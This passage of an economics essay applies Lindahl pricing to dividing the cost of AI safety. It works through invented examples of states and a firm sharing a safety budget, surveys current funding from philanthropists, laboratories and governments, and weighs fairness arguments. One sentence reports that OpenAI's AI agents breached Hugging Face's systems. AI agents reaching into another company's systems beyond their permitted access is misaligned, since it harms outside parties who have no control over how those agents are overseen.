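# Lindahl pricing as a benchmark for fair shares of AI safety costs

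## Public goods and the cost of AI safety

Lindahl pricing is a rule for dividing the cost of a public good, which one party can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can be kept from using. Each party pays in proportion to what one more unit of the good is worth to it, and the rule sets the shares so that all parties want the same amount. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl worked out the idea in 1919 with taxes in mind. Economists use it mostly as a benchmark for judging real budgets, few of which follow it.

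Lindahl pricing could also be applied to AI safety, which covers measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. Much of the benefit reaches states and firms that paid nothing for it. Governments, AI laboratories and philanthropists each pay for some of the work, but no common rule sets their shares.

### Why voluntary contributions fall short

A good can have one of the two properties in the definition without the other. An academic journal serves any number of readers equally well, but its publisher can lock out people who don't subscribe. Any fleet can catch ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for the rest. A public good has both properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives three global examples: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war.

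Economists decide how much of a public good is worth buying by looking at its marginal benefit, which is the amount of money one more unit is worth to a party. Suppose three countries can pay for rounds of safety testing on a new AI model, at $10 million a round, with the results open to all. Early rounds catch the worst faults, so the first round is worth $12 million to each country, the second $8 million, the third $5 million and the fourth $3 million. All three countries use the same results, so their marginal benefits add up to $36 million for the first round, $24 million for the second, $15 million for the third and $9 million for the fourth. The efficient number of rounds is three, because the third is worth more than it costs and the fourth is worth less.

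Without an agreement, the countries stop well before that. One of them may buy the first round, which is worth $12 million to that country. None buys a second, because the buyer would pay $10 million for a benefit of $8 million, while its neighbours would gain another $16 million. The voluntary outcome, in which each party chooses its own contribution and takes the others' as given, is therefore one round instead of three, and the group nets $26 million instead of $45 million.

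The two countries that paid nothing come out ahead of the one that paid. Economists call this free-riding, which means using a good while leaving others to pay for it. It gives every country a reason to wait and see whether another will pay first. The problem gets worse as more countries benefit. With ten such countries, the fourth round would be worth $30 million to the group, three times its cost, but countries acting voluntarily would still fund only one round.

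It would not be zero, though. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for parties with enough at stake, and enough money, to supply a public good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in that position on AI safety, setting and enforcing standards for their own reasons and protecting others as a result. But they also say that a state that spends on safety may fear that its rival is putting the same money into offensive AI. Such a state risks losing ground as well as paying for its neighbours. In the testing example, the country that bought the first round still gained $2 million. If a rival could use the delay to pull ahead, the country might not buy even that round.

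### Which safety work is public

AI safety is too broad to price as a single good. A lower risk of catastrophe is fully a public good, since it protects Peru as well as the United States, whoever paid for it. The inputs are ordinary private goods, because a chip or researcher busy in one laboratory is not available to another. Knowledge falls in between. A firm can use intellectual property to withhold a safety technique for a time, but Blomquist and colleagues expect most such techniques to spread, because AI researchers have long posted their papers and code openly.

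Published alignment research (research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) is close to a pure public good, because any laboratory can use it without leaving less for others. The same is true of shared evaluations, which are common tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Incident reports are also public goods, but while everyone can learn from a report of a failure, the firm that files it bears the embarrassment. The firm best placed to report a failure therefore has a private reason not to.

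A firm's testing of its own product is partly a private good and partly a public one. Testing reduces lawsuits and increases customers' trust, and firms will pay for a fair amount of it for those reasons alone. Monitoring a firm's own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is similar. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figure for the extra computing its new safety monitoring needs, about 20%. OpenAI gets much of the benefit, since it has to be able to trust what its agents do on its own systems. But outsiders also benefit. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how closely OpenAI watched them. A cost-sharing scheme would have no reason to pay for testing and monitoring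 that firms would buy anyway. It would cover only the additional part that protects other people, and nobody has a precise way to find where that part begins.

Safety work that also makes AI systems more capable is a harder case still. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and try to sort safety work by whether it can be separated from capability gains. Their separable category includes tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, incident response plans, auditing tools, and basic controls such as shutdown mechanisms. Their entangled category includes technical alignment research, reliability improvements, evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on work too large or too difficult for people to check unaided).

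The two lists overlap. Blomquist and colleagues give interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as an example of work that could improve oversight and also enable riskier applications. A few paragraphs later, they name interpretability tools among the things that developers can credibly separate from capabilities. Both statements may be true of different tools, but someone drawing up a shared budget would have to decide case by case. The overlap also means that published alignment research, the most public kind of spending, can be the kind that a government least wants to share, because publishing a technique may help a rival build stronger models. A laboratory can also describe capability work as safety work to gain credit or money for it, which Blomquist and colleagues, borrowing an existing term, call "safety-washing".

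A rule for splitting costs applies much more naturally to AI safety research, testing and monitoring than to a promise not to race. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett that sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. It classed the technical problem of controlling a very powerful AI as a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids, because one country or coalition can solve it for everyone. It classed keeping any one country from seizing the benefits of such a system for itself as "mutual restraint", like the non-use of nuclear weapons. In Barrett's scheme, a best effort needs cost sharing when countries supply it together, but mutual restraint doesn't, because countries supply it by refraining from something. Restraint does still mean forgoing profit or advantage.

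### The case for treating safety as a global public good, and its limits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the paper by Blomquist and colleagues in March 2025. The paper's sixteen authors include researchers at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Western institutes, and according to a note, not all of them agree with every point.

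The paper argues, largely as above, that markets will supply too little safety because a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure and captures only part of the benefit. Governments therefore have a reason to invest and coordinate, and they can draw on what they have learned in climate policy and public health. The paper also argues that a global scheme is unlikely to arrive all at once. Nuclear, aviation and food safety rules mostly began as national rules, often after a local accident, and became international later.

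At present, people can say that AI safety is the job of a handful of leading laboratories and states. Calling it a global public good makes it everybody's job, which may let those few avoid responsibility. This worry applies directly to Lindahl pricing, because it charges parties according to what they gain, regardless of who created the danger.

There is also a question of equity, because most of the risk comes from a few countries but the consequences could reach all of them. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, much as they saw emissions limits in the climate talks. Some critics go further and argue that the language of global public goods has helped powerful states impose uniform duties for problems those states mostly caused.

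The last concern in the paper is that if everyone expects a company to give away its safety advances, the company has less reason to fund them, and free-riding gets worse. This is a real risk for any scheme that relies on sharing without payment. The objection is weaker against a scheme that pays companies for what they share, but the paper does not settle on one. According to the paper, the framework still "needs to address how to fairly distribute the costs and benefits" of safety research.

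### Who pays for AI safety now

The clearest accounts of AI safety funding come from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder in the field and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. They exclude biosecurity, which accounts for more than $150 million so far in 2026. Because the totals are commitments and many grants run for years, much of the money committed in 2026 will be spent later. Such grants include $68 million over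 three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the forum LessWrong, gives rougher numbers for the other donors. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, reported a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million that year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had made about $130 million in grants and planned to reach $1 billion. Those two figures cover all its causes, including medical research. Many of the digest's figures are best guesses, and money that passes from one funder to another can appear twice.

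Laboratories disclose less, and in different units. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how laboratories allocate their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned that this share is a poor measure of total effort because safety research usually needs far less computing than training a frontier model does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share also leaves out salaries.

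Applying the 6% to Anthropic's computing bill would not convert it into dollars either, because the bill covers all of the company's computing and infrastructure, not just research. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. For scale, the largest charitable funder's commitments for a whole year are roughly a tenth of that quarterly amount.

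Governments pay for AI safety through public institutes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for the AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A further £165 million goes to a biosecurity initiative that will use AI to detect biological threats, so it falls only partly under AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the initiative's new laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The chip maker NVIDIA has also pledged support in kind, giving British safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

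These numbers show that the cost is divided more according to wealth and conviction than benefit. For example, Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Stan notes that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, so donors had paid to build a team that OpenAI then needed. The numbers can't be meaningfully added together, because they mix multi-year grants, a week's share of computing, an increase in a budget and credits for a company's own products. They also don't show whether total spending is too low, because that depends on what safety is worth, which is much harder to estimate.

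The money may also become less independent of the industry. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of the laboratories would then rise and fall with their share prices.

### Lindahl's question

Lindahl started from a much smaller problem. In *Just Taxation*, the English version of his chapter, Lindahl (1958) imagines only two groups of taxpayers, a relatively well-to-do group, A, and a relatively poor group, B. Everyone within a group pays the same price for public services. The open question is how A and B divide the total cost.

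Lindahl treated the size of the budget and the division of its cost as one problem, because each group's share of the cost affects how large a budget it wants. If group A pays four-fifths of the cost and group B pays one-fifth, A will favour a small budget and B a large one. *Lindahl on Public Finance*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, calls this treatment of "just" taxation perhaps his most important contribution.

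Lindahl took the insistence on agreement from his teacher Knut Wicksell, who argued in 1896 that taxes should rest on the near-unanimous consent of the people who pay them. According to a course text from INFLIBNET, India's university library network, Lindahl added that people value public services differently, so they can all consent only if they pay different prices.

For states and laboratories, the question is how much AI safety to provide and how to divide the cost so that all of them could freely agree to pay.

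## How Lindahl shares are calculated

Lindahl's procedure works like an auction in which each bidder sees a different price. An organiser tells each party what fraction of the cost it would bear, and each party answers with the amount of the public good it would want at that fraction. If the answers differ, the organiser raises the fraction for parties that asked for a lot, lowers it for parties that asked for little, and asks again. The process stops when all parties want the same amount and their payments cover its cost, an outcome economists call a Lindahl equilibrium.

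*Climate change control* (Groot and Swart, 2017) illustrates Lindahl's procedure with two people who share a house and disagree about how clean it should be. If they split the cleaning equally, they still disagree about the total hours, because the tidier one wants more. Under Lindahl's procedure, the tidier one does a larger share of the work, set so that both want the same total number of hours.

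### Four actors and one budget

Suppose State A, State B, State C and Firm F are deciding on a joint AI safety budget of G billion dollars. Each actor gains k × ln G from the budget, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is the actor's perceived risk (the probability it assigns to an AI catastrophe) multiplied by its stake (the money it would lose in one). All the figures are invented.

| Actor | Perceived risk | Stake ($bn) | k | Budget wanted at a 25% share ($bn) | Lindahl share | Payment ($bn) |
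|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10% | 100 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 10 |
| State B | 1% | 500 | 5 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| State C | 10% | 30 | 3 | 12 | 15% | 3 |
| Firm F | 2% | 100 | 2 | 8 | 10% | 2 |

State B has by far the most to lose, but its k is only half of State A's because it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Estimating real risks and stakes is a separate and much harder task.

With this formula, an actor's marginal benefit is k/G, so each extra dollar is worth less as the budget grows. An extra dollar is worth $2 to State A when the budget is $5bn and 50 cents when it is $20bn.

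If the organiser starts by charging each actor a quarter of the cost, each wants the budget to grow until another dollar of safety spending is worth only 25 cents to it, the amount it would pay. State A asks for $40bn and Firm F for $8bn, with the other two in between. State A's share is too low, and State C's and Firm F's are too high. With shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent, all four want the same budget, $20bn.

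The organiser could also skip the bidding and solve for the shares. An actor with share s wants a budget of k/s. The shares have to be proportional to the ks for all four actors to want the same budget, and they have to add up to 1. The ks add up to 20, so each actor's share is k/20 and the budget is $20bn.

### The Samuelson condition

Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, set out the general argument in a few lines. Let one unit of the good cost c, and let party i pay a personal price pᵢ for each unit. If the good is worth vᵢ(G) to that party, it asks for the amount that makes vᵢ(G) − pᵢG as large as possible. At that amount its marginal benefit equals its price:

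vᵢ′(G) = pᵢ

The prices add up to c, because together they have to cover the cost. When every party asks for the same G, the marginal benefits therefore add up to c as well:

v₁′(G) + v₂′(G) + … + vₙ′(G) = c

This test for an efficient amount is called the Samuelson condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson. In the example, the four marginal benefits at G = 20 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to the unit cost of 1.

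The condition picks out the efficient amount because any other budget could be changed in a way that benefits all four actors. If the budget were only $15bn, another dollar would be worth about $1.33 to them together, so they could divide its cost in a way that left each of them better off. At $25bn, the last dollar is worth only 80 cents to them, so they could cut it and share the saving. At $20bn, no such change is left to make. This argument doesn't depend on who pays, so many other ways of splitting $20bn would be just as efficient. The Lindahl split differs in that no actor, facing its own price, wants a different budget. But efficiency doesn't guarantee justice, and Anich and Van Essen (2025) point out in *Just Lindahl Taxation* that it is easy to construct cases in which the Lindahl outcome offends ordinary ideas of economic justice.

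The budget is also efficient only by the actors' own estimates. If State B is wrong to put the risk at 1%, then $20bn is the wrong budget.

Without an agreement, State A would spend until its own marginal benefit, 10/G, fell to 1, which happens at $10bn. At that point another dollar is worth 50 cents to State B, 30 cents to State C and 20 cents to Firm F, so none of them adds anything and State A pays the whole voluntary budget. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* finds the same pattern in a model of computer security: when security depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides.

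Raising the budget from $10bn to $20bn increases the four actors' combined benefit by about $13.9bn at a cost of $10bn, a net gain of $3.9bn. State A still pays $10bn. The others pay for the increase, though each would rather have kept free-riding.

### When a unique solution exists

Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2006), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Some Comparative Statics for Ratio- and Lindahl Equilibria*, run the procedure backwards to determine whether the bidding always ends and whether it could end in more than one place. They start with an amount instead of a set of shares, work out what share of the cost would make each party want exactly that amount, and add up the shares.

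In the example, the sum is 20/G. At a budget of $10bn it is 2, so the four would together be willing to pay twice the cost. At $40bn it is one half, so half the cost would go unpaid. The sum falls as the budget grows and passes through 1 only once, at $20bn. Buchholz and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under the usual textbook assumptions, provided that the sum exceeds 1 for small amounts; otherwise the good isn't worth buying.

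When a new party that values the good joins, the total rises and everyone else's share falls. If another state with a k of 5 joined the four actors, the budget would rise from $20bn to $25bn and State A's share would fall from 50 to 40 percent. Existing members all gain, so they have a reason to want a wide membership.

Marginal benefits can be added up this simply only if each party's willingness to pay for the good does not depend on how much money it has left, an assumption textbooks often leave out. According to Buchholz and Peters (2005), in *Justifying the Lindahl Solution as an Outcome of Fair Cooperation*, Lindahl's own algebra dealt with this special case. The four-actor example uses it too. The assumption is acceptable for a large state paying a fraction of a percent of its income, but less so for a poor state or a young firm, which may value safety less as its bill rises. The calculation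 of shares must then account for income too.

Buchholz and colleagues quote Samuelson's complaint that there is "something circular and unsatisfactory" about the construction. Their proof resolves the mathematical part of the complaint, but the organiser still needs to know every party's marginal benefit, and a party that expects to pay in proportion to the benefit it reports has a reason to understate it.

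### The logarithm is a convenience

The formula k × ln G keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is not a model of risk. State A expects to lose 10% of $100bn, or $10bn, so even perfect safety can't be worth more than $10bn to it. Yet the formula values a $20bn budget at about $30bn, because 10 × ln 20 is about 30. Only the differences between budgets are meaningful, and even those are on the high side. Going from $10bn to $20bn is worth $6.9bn to State A, as if it removed about 70% of the risk State A started with. Every actor also pays exactly its own k whatever the size of the budget, so it pays its entire expected loss in order to reduce that loss.

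Under a more believable formula, each $1bn would remove, say, a tenth of the remaining risk. The efficient budget would then be about $7bn instead of $20bn, and it would roughly halve the risk. Acting alone, State A would spend close to nothing, so the voluntary outcome would look much worse. But the shares would still be 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent, as they would under any formula that multiplies each actor's k by a common function of the budget, because that function cancels out when one actor's marginal benefit is divided by the total.

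The shares in the example are therefore more reliable than the budget. They depend on the actors' relative valuations, while the budget depends on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody knows well. The cancelling requires that safety spending cut everyone's risk in the same proportion. If State C fears AI-designed pathogens and Firm F fears lawsuits over its chatbots, the same project helps them by different amounts, and a single k for each actor is no longer enough.

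### Paying in work or in money

The shares settle who bears the cost, and that leaves open who does the work. Chan and Dinelli (2021), in *Lindahl pricing, three ways*, show that three quite different-looking schemes produce the same result:

- Each party supplies its share of the good directly. State A runs $10bn of safety work, State B $5bn, State C $3bn and Firm F $2bn.
- One party buys everything and the others reimburse it. State A could commission all $20bn and collect $10bn from the other three.
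- Everyone buys what it likes and bills the rest. When Firm F spends a dollar on safety it pays 10 cents of it, and the other three owe the remaining 90 cents.

Under the last scheme, the others contribute nine dollars for every dollar Firm F contributes, but only one for every dollar from State A. Firm F cares least about safety, so it needs the most generous match to want the same budget as State A. Chan and Dinelli note that the scheme fixes the total each party pays, but may not fix how that total is split between the party's own purchases and its transfers to others. This is probably an advantage for AI safety, because a state with plenty of money and few researchers could pay for work done elsewhere.

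Varian shows that when the result depends on the sum of the parties' efforts, the party with the lowest cost should do all the work, even if another party values the result more. Left to themselves, the parties may not arrive at this arrangement, because the party with the highest benefit relative to its own cost does the work, even if another could do it for less.

The direct version of the scheme is also hard to apply when the cost per unit varies. Safety researchers are scarce, so the tenth team probably costs more to hire than the first, and a party told to supply a tenth of the work doesn't know whether it will have to pay for the cheaper or the more expensive teams. Dividing the total cost solves this. Suppose the cost of one more unit rises steadily from almost nothing to $1bn at the twentieth unit. The efficient amount is still 20 units and the shares are unchanged, but the total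 cost is $10bn, so the payments halve to $5bn, $2.5bn, $1.5bn and $1bn. If the organiser charged every unit at the price of the last one, it would collect $20bn, which is $10bn more than the programme costs.

### Negative shares

All four actors so far want more safety at any budget, even if they don't want to pay for it. Some real ones might not. Van Essen and colleagues built their laboratory experiment around three players, one of whom wants some of the public good but less than the efficient amount. The marginal benefits are 22 − 2G, 16 − 2G and 28 − 2G, and each unit costs 12. Adding up the marginal benefits and setting the sum equal to the cost gives

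66 − 6G = 12

so G = 9. The personal prices are the marginal benefits at that amount: 4, −2 and 10. They add up to 12, as they should. Over nine units the players with positive prices pay 36 and 90, and the player with the price of −2 receives 18.

That player, whose marginal benefit is 16 − 2G, would stop at eight units even if they were free. The ninth unit harms it, and the negative price compensates for that harm. But the price applies to all nine units, including the eight that benefit the player, so it collects 18 even though the ninth unit reduces its total benefit by only 1.

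The same thing can happen in the four-actor example. Suppose that safety work delays Firm F's products, and that each $1bn in the budget costs the firm $0.25bn in lost profit. Firm F's marginal benefit is now 2/G − 0.25, which turns negative once the budget passes $8bn. The Samuelson condition becomes

20/G − 0.25 = 1

and the efficient budget falls from $20bn to $16bn, because lost profit is a real cost that the calculation has to include. The three states pay $10bn, $5bn and $3bn, as before. That comes to $18bn for $16bn of safety, and the other $2bn goes to Firm F, which used to pay $2bn.

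So an actor that would lose from slower AI development can receive money from people who fear that development, even if the actor is building the systems they fear. Many people would find this perverse, and it is the opposite of what the polluter-pays principle recommends. It also gives firms a strong reason to exaggerate their losses from delay. Some theorists rule the case out from the start. Buchholz and colleagues require every share to be zero or more, and Buchholz and Peters require every party to pay something.

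This problem also arises in climate economics. Groot and Swart observe that Russia, Canada and Greenland might gain from warming. Their shares would then be negative, and other countries would have to compensate them for losses such as farmland that never thaws. Physics World's *US, India and Saudi Arabia could be biggest climate losers* describes estimates of the damage that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to each country. For 2020 the figure was negative for Canada, northern Europe and the former Soviet Union, though continued warming would probably turn it positive. According to *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026), however, these estimates rest on a misspecified model that overstates the harm to hot countries. The researchers who made the estimates also noticed that Canada and northern Europe lead on climate policy despite their negative figures. A state's estimated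 losses may therefore be a poor guide to what it will agree to.

Whether Firm F pays or receives money depends on what it was entitled to do before bargaining began. The calculation above assumes that it may develop AI as fast as it likes unless somebody pays it for restraint. *A model for global cooperation on climate change* (Kallio, Vehviläinen and Virta, 2023) uses the opposite arrangement. Each region pays a tax on its own emissions at a single global rate and receives compensation for total emissions at its own rate. The compensation rates add up to the tax rate, so total taxes equal total compensation. In an AI version, developers, including Firm F, would pay for each unit of risk they create, and every state would receive compensation according to how much that risk harms it. Kallio and colleagues acknowledge that Lindahl's solution takes the parties' initial endowments as given and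 that choosing this solution is a normative decision.

Much less theory exists for things that harm everybody. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) considers groups that have to choose among options that all harm their members, and reports "essentially no literature" on Lindahl equilibria for such cases. The definition it tries out allows inefficient outcomes. Treating safety as a good that some actors dislike therefore has more theoretical support than treating AI risk as a bad to be divided among its victims.

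### When safety work also benefits the firm that does it

Firm F's safety testing may also bring it private benefits, such as fewer lawsuits. Economists call a good with both public and private benefits an impure public good, or say that it yields joint products. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) is an early paper on the subject. Peacekeeping is a familiar example. Pakistan and Nigeria send large contingents to United Nations missions partly because their troops get money and training in return, according to *International Alliances*, a set of lecture slides.

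Suppose that Firm F carries out all the safety work in the example, and that every dollar of it brings the firm 20 cents in private gains. Those 20 cents are a benefit like any other, so they go into the Samuelson condition:

20/G + 0.20 = 1

The efficient budget rises from $20bn to $25bn. The states still pay $10bn, $5bn and $3bn, but Firm F now pays $7bn instead of $2bn, so its share rises from 10 to 28 percent. Firm F isn't worse off, because the extra $5bn buys it private gains worth $5bn and it still pays $2bn for the public part.

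If the organiser didn't know about the private gains, it would set the budget at $20bn and charge Firm F $2bn, and the firm would receive another $4bn in benefits. A firm therefore has an incentive to present its own testing as a public service.

A flat private gain of 20 cents on every dollar is unrealistic, since the first rounds of testing probably do the most for a firm's reputation and later ones very little. Suppose instead that Firm F would spend $4bn on testing for its own reasons, and that further testing brings it no private gain. The efficient total is then $20bn again, because the last dollar has only public benefits. Firm F already covers $4bn of that, which leaves $16bn to share. State A pays $8bn, State B $4bn, State C $2.4bn and Firm F $1.6bn on top of its own $4bn. The private gain lowers everyone's bill here, whereas in the previous case it led to more safety for the same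 money. To tell the two cases apart, an organiser would have to know what the firm would have done without the scheme, and only the firm can say.

### When the least careful developer sets the level

The calculations so far treat a dollar of safety work as equally useful no matter who spends it. This is roughly true of published research, but much less true of keeping dangerous models under control. If several developers have equally powerful models, and a failure at any of them would harm everyone, extra care by the most careful developer does little good while another remains careless.

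Economists call this a weakest-link good. The standard example, from Jack Hirshleifer, is a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) regard goods of roughly this type as common in cross-border problems, including the control of computer viruses.

To adapt the example, let each of the four actors be responsible for one developer, and let m be the smallest amount, in billions of dollars, that any of them spends on its developer's safety. Each actor's benefit is now k × ln m. Raising m by one unit costs 4 instead of 1, because all four have to spend more. The Samuelson condition is

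20/m = 4

so m = 5. Each developer gets $5bn of safety work, and the total is $20bn, the same as before.

The Lindahl shares don't change either, so the actors still pay $10bn, $5bn, $3bn and $2bn. But the work can no longer be done wherever it is cheapest or wherever the funding is. State A spends $5bn on its own developer and sends another $5bn abroad. State B covers its own costs exactly. State C receives $2bn and Firm F receives $3bn, because each has to do $5bn of work and neither values safety enough to pay the full amount. Under a rule requiring every actor to spend its Lindahl share at home, Firm F would spend only $2bn, and everyone's protection would be limited to that level.

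That is also the best possible voluntary outcome. Acting alone, State A would like a standard of $10bn, State B $5bn, State C $3bn and Firm F $2bn. Nobody gains by going beyond the lowest of these, so the least concerned actor sets the level for all. When efforts add up, the most concerned actor sets it instead. Varian shows that any common level between zero and $2bn can persist, since an actor that raised its spending alone would get nothing for it. He regards the highest of these levels as the likely one.

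The gap comes entirely from the differences between the actors. If all four had a k of 5, each would voluntarily choose $5bn, which is also the efficient level. They would need to coordinate, but no money would have to change hands. When the actors are unequal, the Lindahl transfers bring large benefits and leave all four better off than under the voluntary outcome, which isn't true when efforts add up. New entrants also have the opposite effect to the one they have when efforts add up. A fifth developer under an actor with a k of 1 would lower the voluntary level from $2bn to $1bn.

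Varian also considers liability as an alternative to sharing costs. A negligence rule can produce the efficient level of care in the weakest-link case, whereas making a party pay for any accident, however careful it was, doesn't generally do so. Under a negligence rule, a court sets the standard of due care at the efficient level, and a party that falls below it owes the other party's losses if the system fails. This gives the least concerned party a reason to meet the standard without payment from the others, but only where a court has authority over all of them and the party at fault can afford the damages.

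A state that worries about its neighbours' carelessness might protect itself instead of waiting for either solution. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, points out that an islander can build a wall around his own land as well as along the shore. The extra side costs more, but the wall protects him whatever his neighbour does. If the neighbour cares little enough, both can be better off this way than with a common wall. State A could likewise spend money on protecting its own power grid and hospitals from other people's AI systems. The cheaper that is, the less it will offer State C and Firm F to improve their safety. Against a pathogen or a system that spreads by itself, State A may be unable to protect itself alone, and its willingness to pay for its neighbours' safety would then be close to the full amount in the example.

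## Whether paying in proportion to benefit is fair

Economists usually defend Lindahl shares by comparing them to market prices. Buchholz and Peters find this unconvincing because the market is imaginary and the comparison doesn't explain why the result would be just. They start instead from conditions that a fair split might have to meet, and prove that only the Lindahl outcome meets them.

### Fairness conditions that lead to Lindahl shares

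The conditions compare payments after adjusting for how much each party values the good. At a budget of $20bn, State A values an extra dollar of safety five times as much as Firm F does. If both paid $5bn, the firm would get much less for its money. Buchholz and Peters express the adjustment in three ways:

- Benefit principle: each party pays its marginal benefit multiplied by the amount of the good.
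- Proportional contributions: if one party's marginal benefit is twice another's, it pays twice as much.
- Equal sacrifice: each party's payment, divided by its marginal benefit, comes to the same number.

The benefit principle leads to the Lindahl outcome by itself. Proportional contributions and equal sacrifice lead there only if the budget is also efficient.

The four-actor example meets all of these conditions. At $20bn, an extra dollar is worth 50 cents to State A, so the benefit principle charges State A half of $20bn, or $10bn. The same calculation gives $5bn for State B, $3bn for State C and $2bn for Firm F. These four amounts are the Lindahl payments. Dividing each actor's payment, in billions of dollars, by its marginal benefit gives 20 for all four. If each paid an equal $5bn, the result would be 10 for State A and 50 for Firm F.

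Suppose the good costs $1 a unit, so the payments for G units must add up to G dollars. Under the benefit principle, each party pays its marginal benefit times G, so the payments also add up to G times the sum of the marginal benefits. Both can be true only if the marginal benefits add up to 1, which is the Samuelson condition, so the amount is efficient. Each party's price per unit equals its marginal benefit, so none of them wants more or less of the good, and the result is a Lindahl equilibrium.

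Equal sacrifice means that each party pays the same number c times its marginal benefit. If the amount is efficient, the marginal benefits add up to 1, so the payments add up to c. The payments also add up to G, so c equals G, and each party pays what the benefit principle requires. Proportional contributions is the same condition as equal sacrifice, written for two parties at a time.

Efficiency matters here because a budget can be divided fairly and still be far too small. Suppose the four actors agreed on only $10bn and paid $5bn, $2.5bn, $1.5bn and $1bn. Their sacrifices would be equal, but all four would gain from doubling the budget.

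Buchholz and Peters also show that a much milder condition is enough. Suppose only that the budget is efficient and that no party pays more than its marginal benefit times the amount. These upper limits add up to exactly the cost, so if one party paid less than its limit, another would have to pay more than its own. Each party must therefore pay exactly its limit.

*Kant and Lindahl* (Roemer and Silvestre, 2023) derives the same shares from Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. State A would like to cut its own payment by a tenth, but if every state had to do the same, the budget would fall to $18bn, and State A would rather keep paying its full share. The same is true of the other three states.

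These results make the Lindahl outcome look less arbitrary, but they depend mostly on the adjustment for marginal benefit. Buchholz and Peters, for example, describe equal sacrifice as a kind of freedom from envy. State A pays $10bn and Firm F pays only $2bn, but State A values safety five times as much, so the adjustment raises the firm's bill to $10bn. On this view, State A has no reason to envy the firm. This won't persuade someone who doubts that caring more about safety is a reason to pay more for it. "Sacrifice" here also has little to do with hardship. State C may suffer much more from paying $3bn than State A does from paying $10bn if State C would otherwise have spent the money on hospitals.

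### Why no group could do better alone

Another argument for Lindahl shares is that they give nobody a reason to break away. In economics, an outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off using only its own resources. Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, proved that Lindahl outcomes are in the core. Kroer and Peters (2026), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, give a short version of the argument.

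Suppose State A and State B had a plan of their own that both preferred. Each already has the best combination of safety and leftover money it can afford at its Lindahl price, so the plan must be too expensive for each of them at that price. Together, then, they can't afford the plan at their Lindahl prices, which add up to 75 cents per dollar of safety because State C and Firm F pay the other 25 cents. On their own, State A and State B would have to pay the full dollar, so they couldn't afford the plan that way either.

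In the example, the best State A and State B could do alone is to spend $15bn and get $15bn of safety. Under the Lindahl shares they also pay $15bn, but they get $20bn of safety.

Many other splits pass this test. Even an equal split does in the example, because Firm F would prefer to act alone only if its bill exceeded about $6.6bn. That figure depends heavily on the logarithm. Under the more believable formula from earlier, which gave a budget of about $7bn, the protection would be worth only about $1.05bn to Firm F. The firm would leave under an equal split, which would charge it nearly $1.8bn, but its Lindahl payment would be $0.7bn. The core therefore rules out some splits but doesn't single out Lindahl's, and adding more parties doesn't necessarily narrow the range of splits that pass.

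The core also assumes that a group that leaves gets only the safety it pays for. In practice, a state that left an agreement would still benefit from what the others spent. In *Lindahl Equilibrium Versus Voluntary Contribution to a Public Good*, Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2006) note that without side payments some parties may prefer the voluntary outcome to the Lindahl one.

### Splitting a budget between projects

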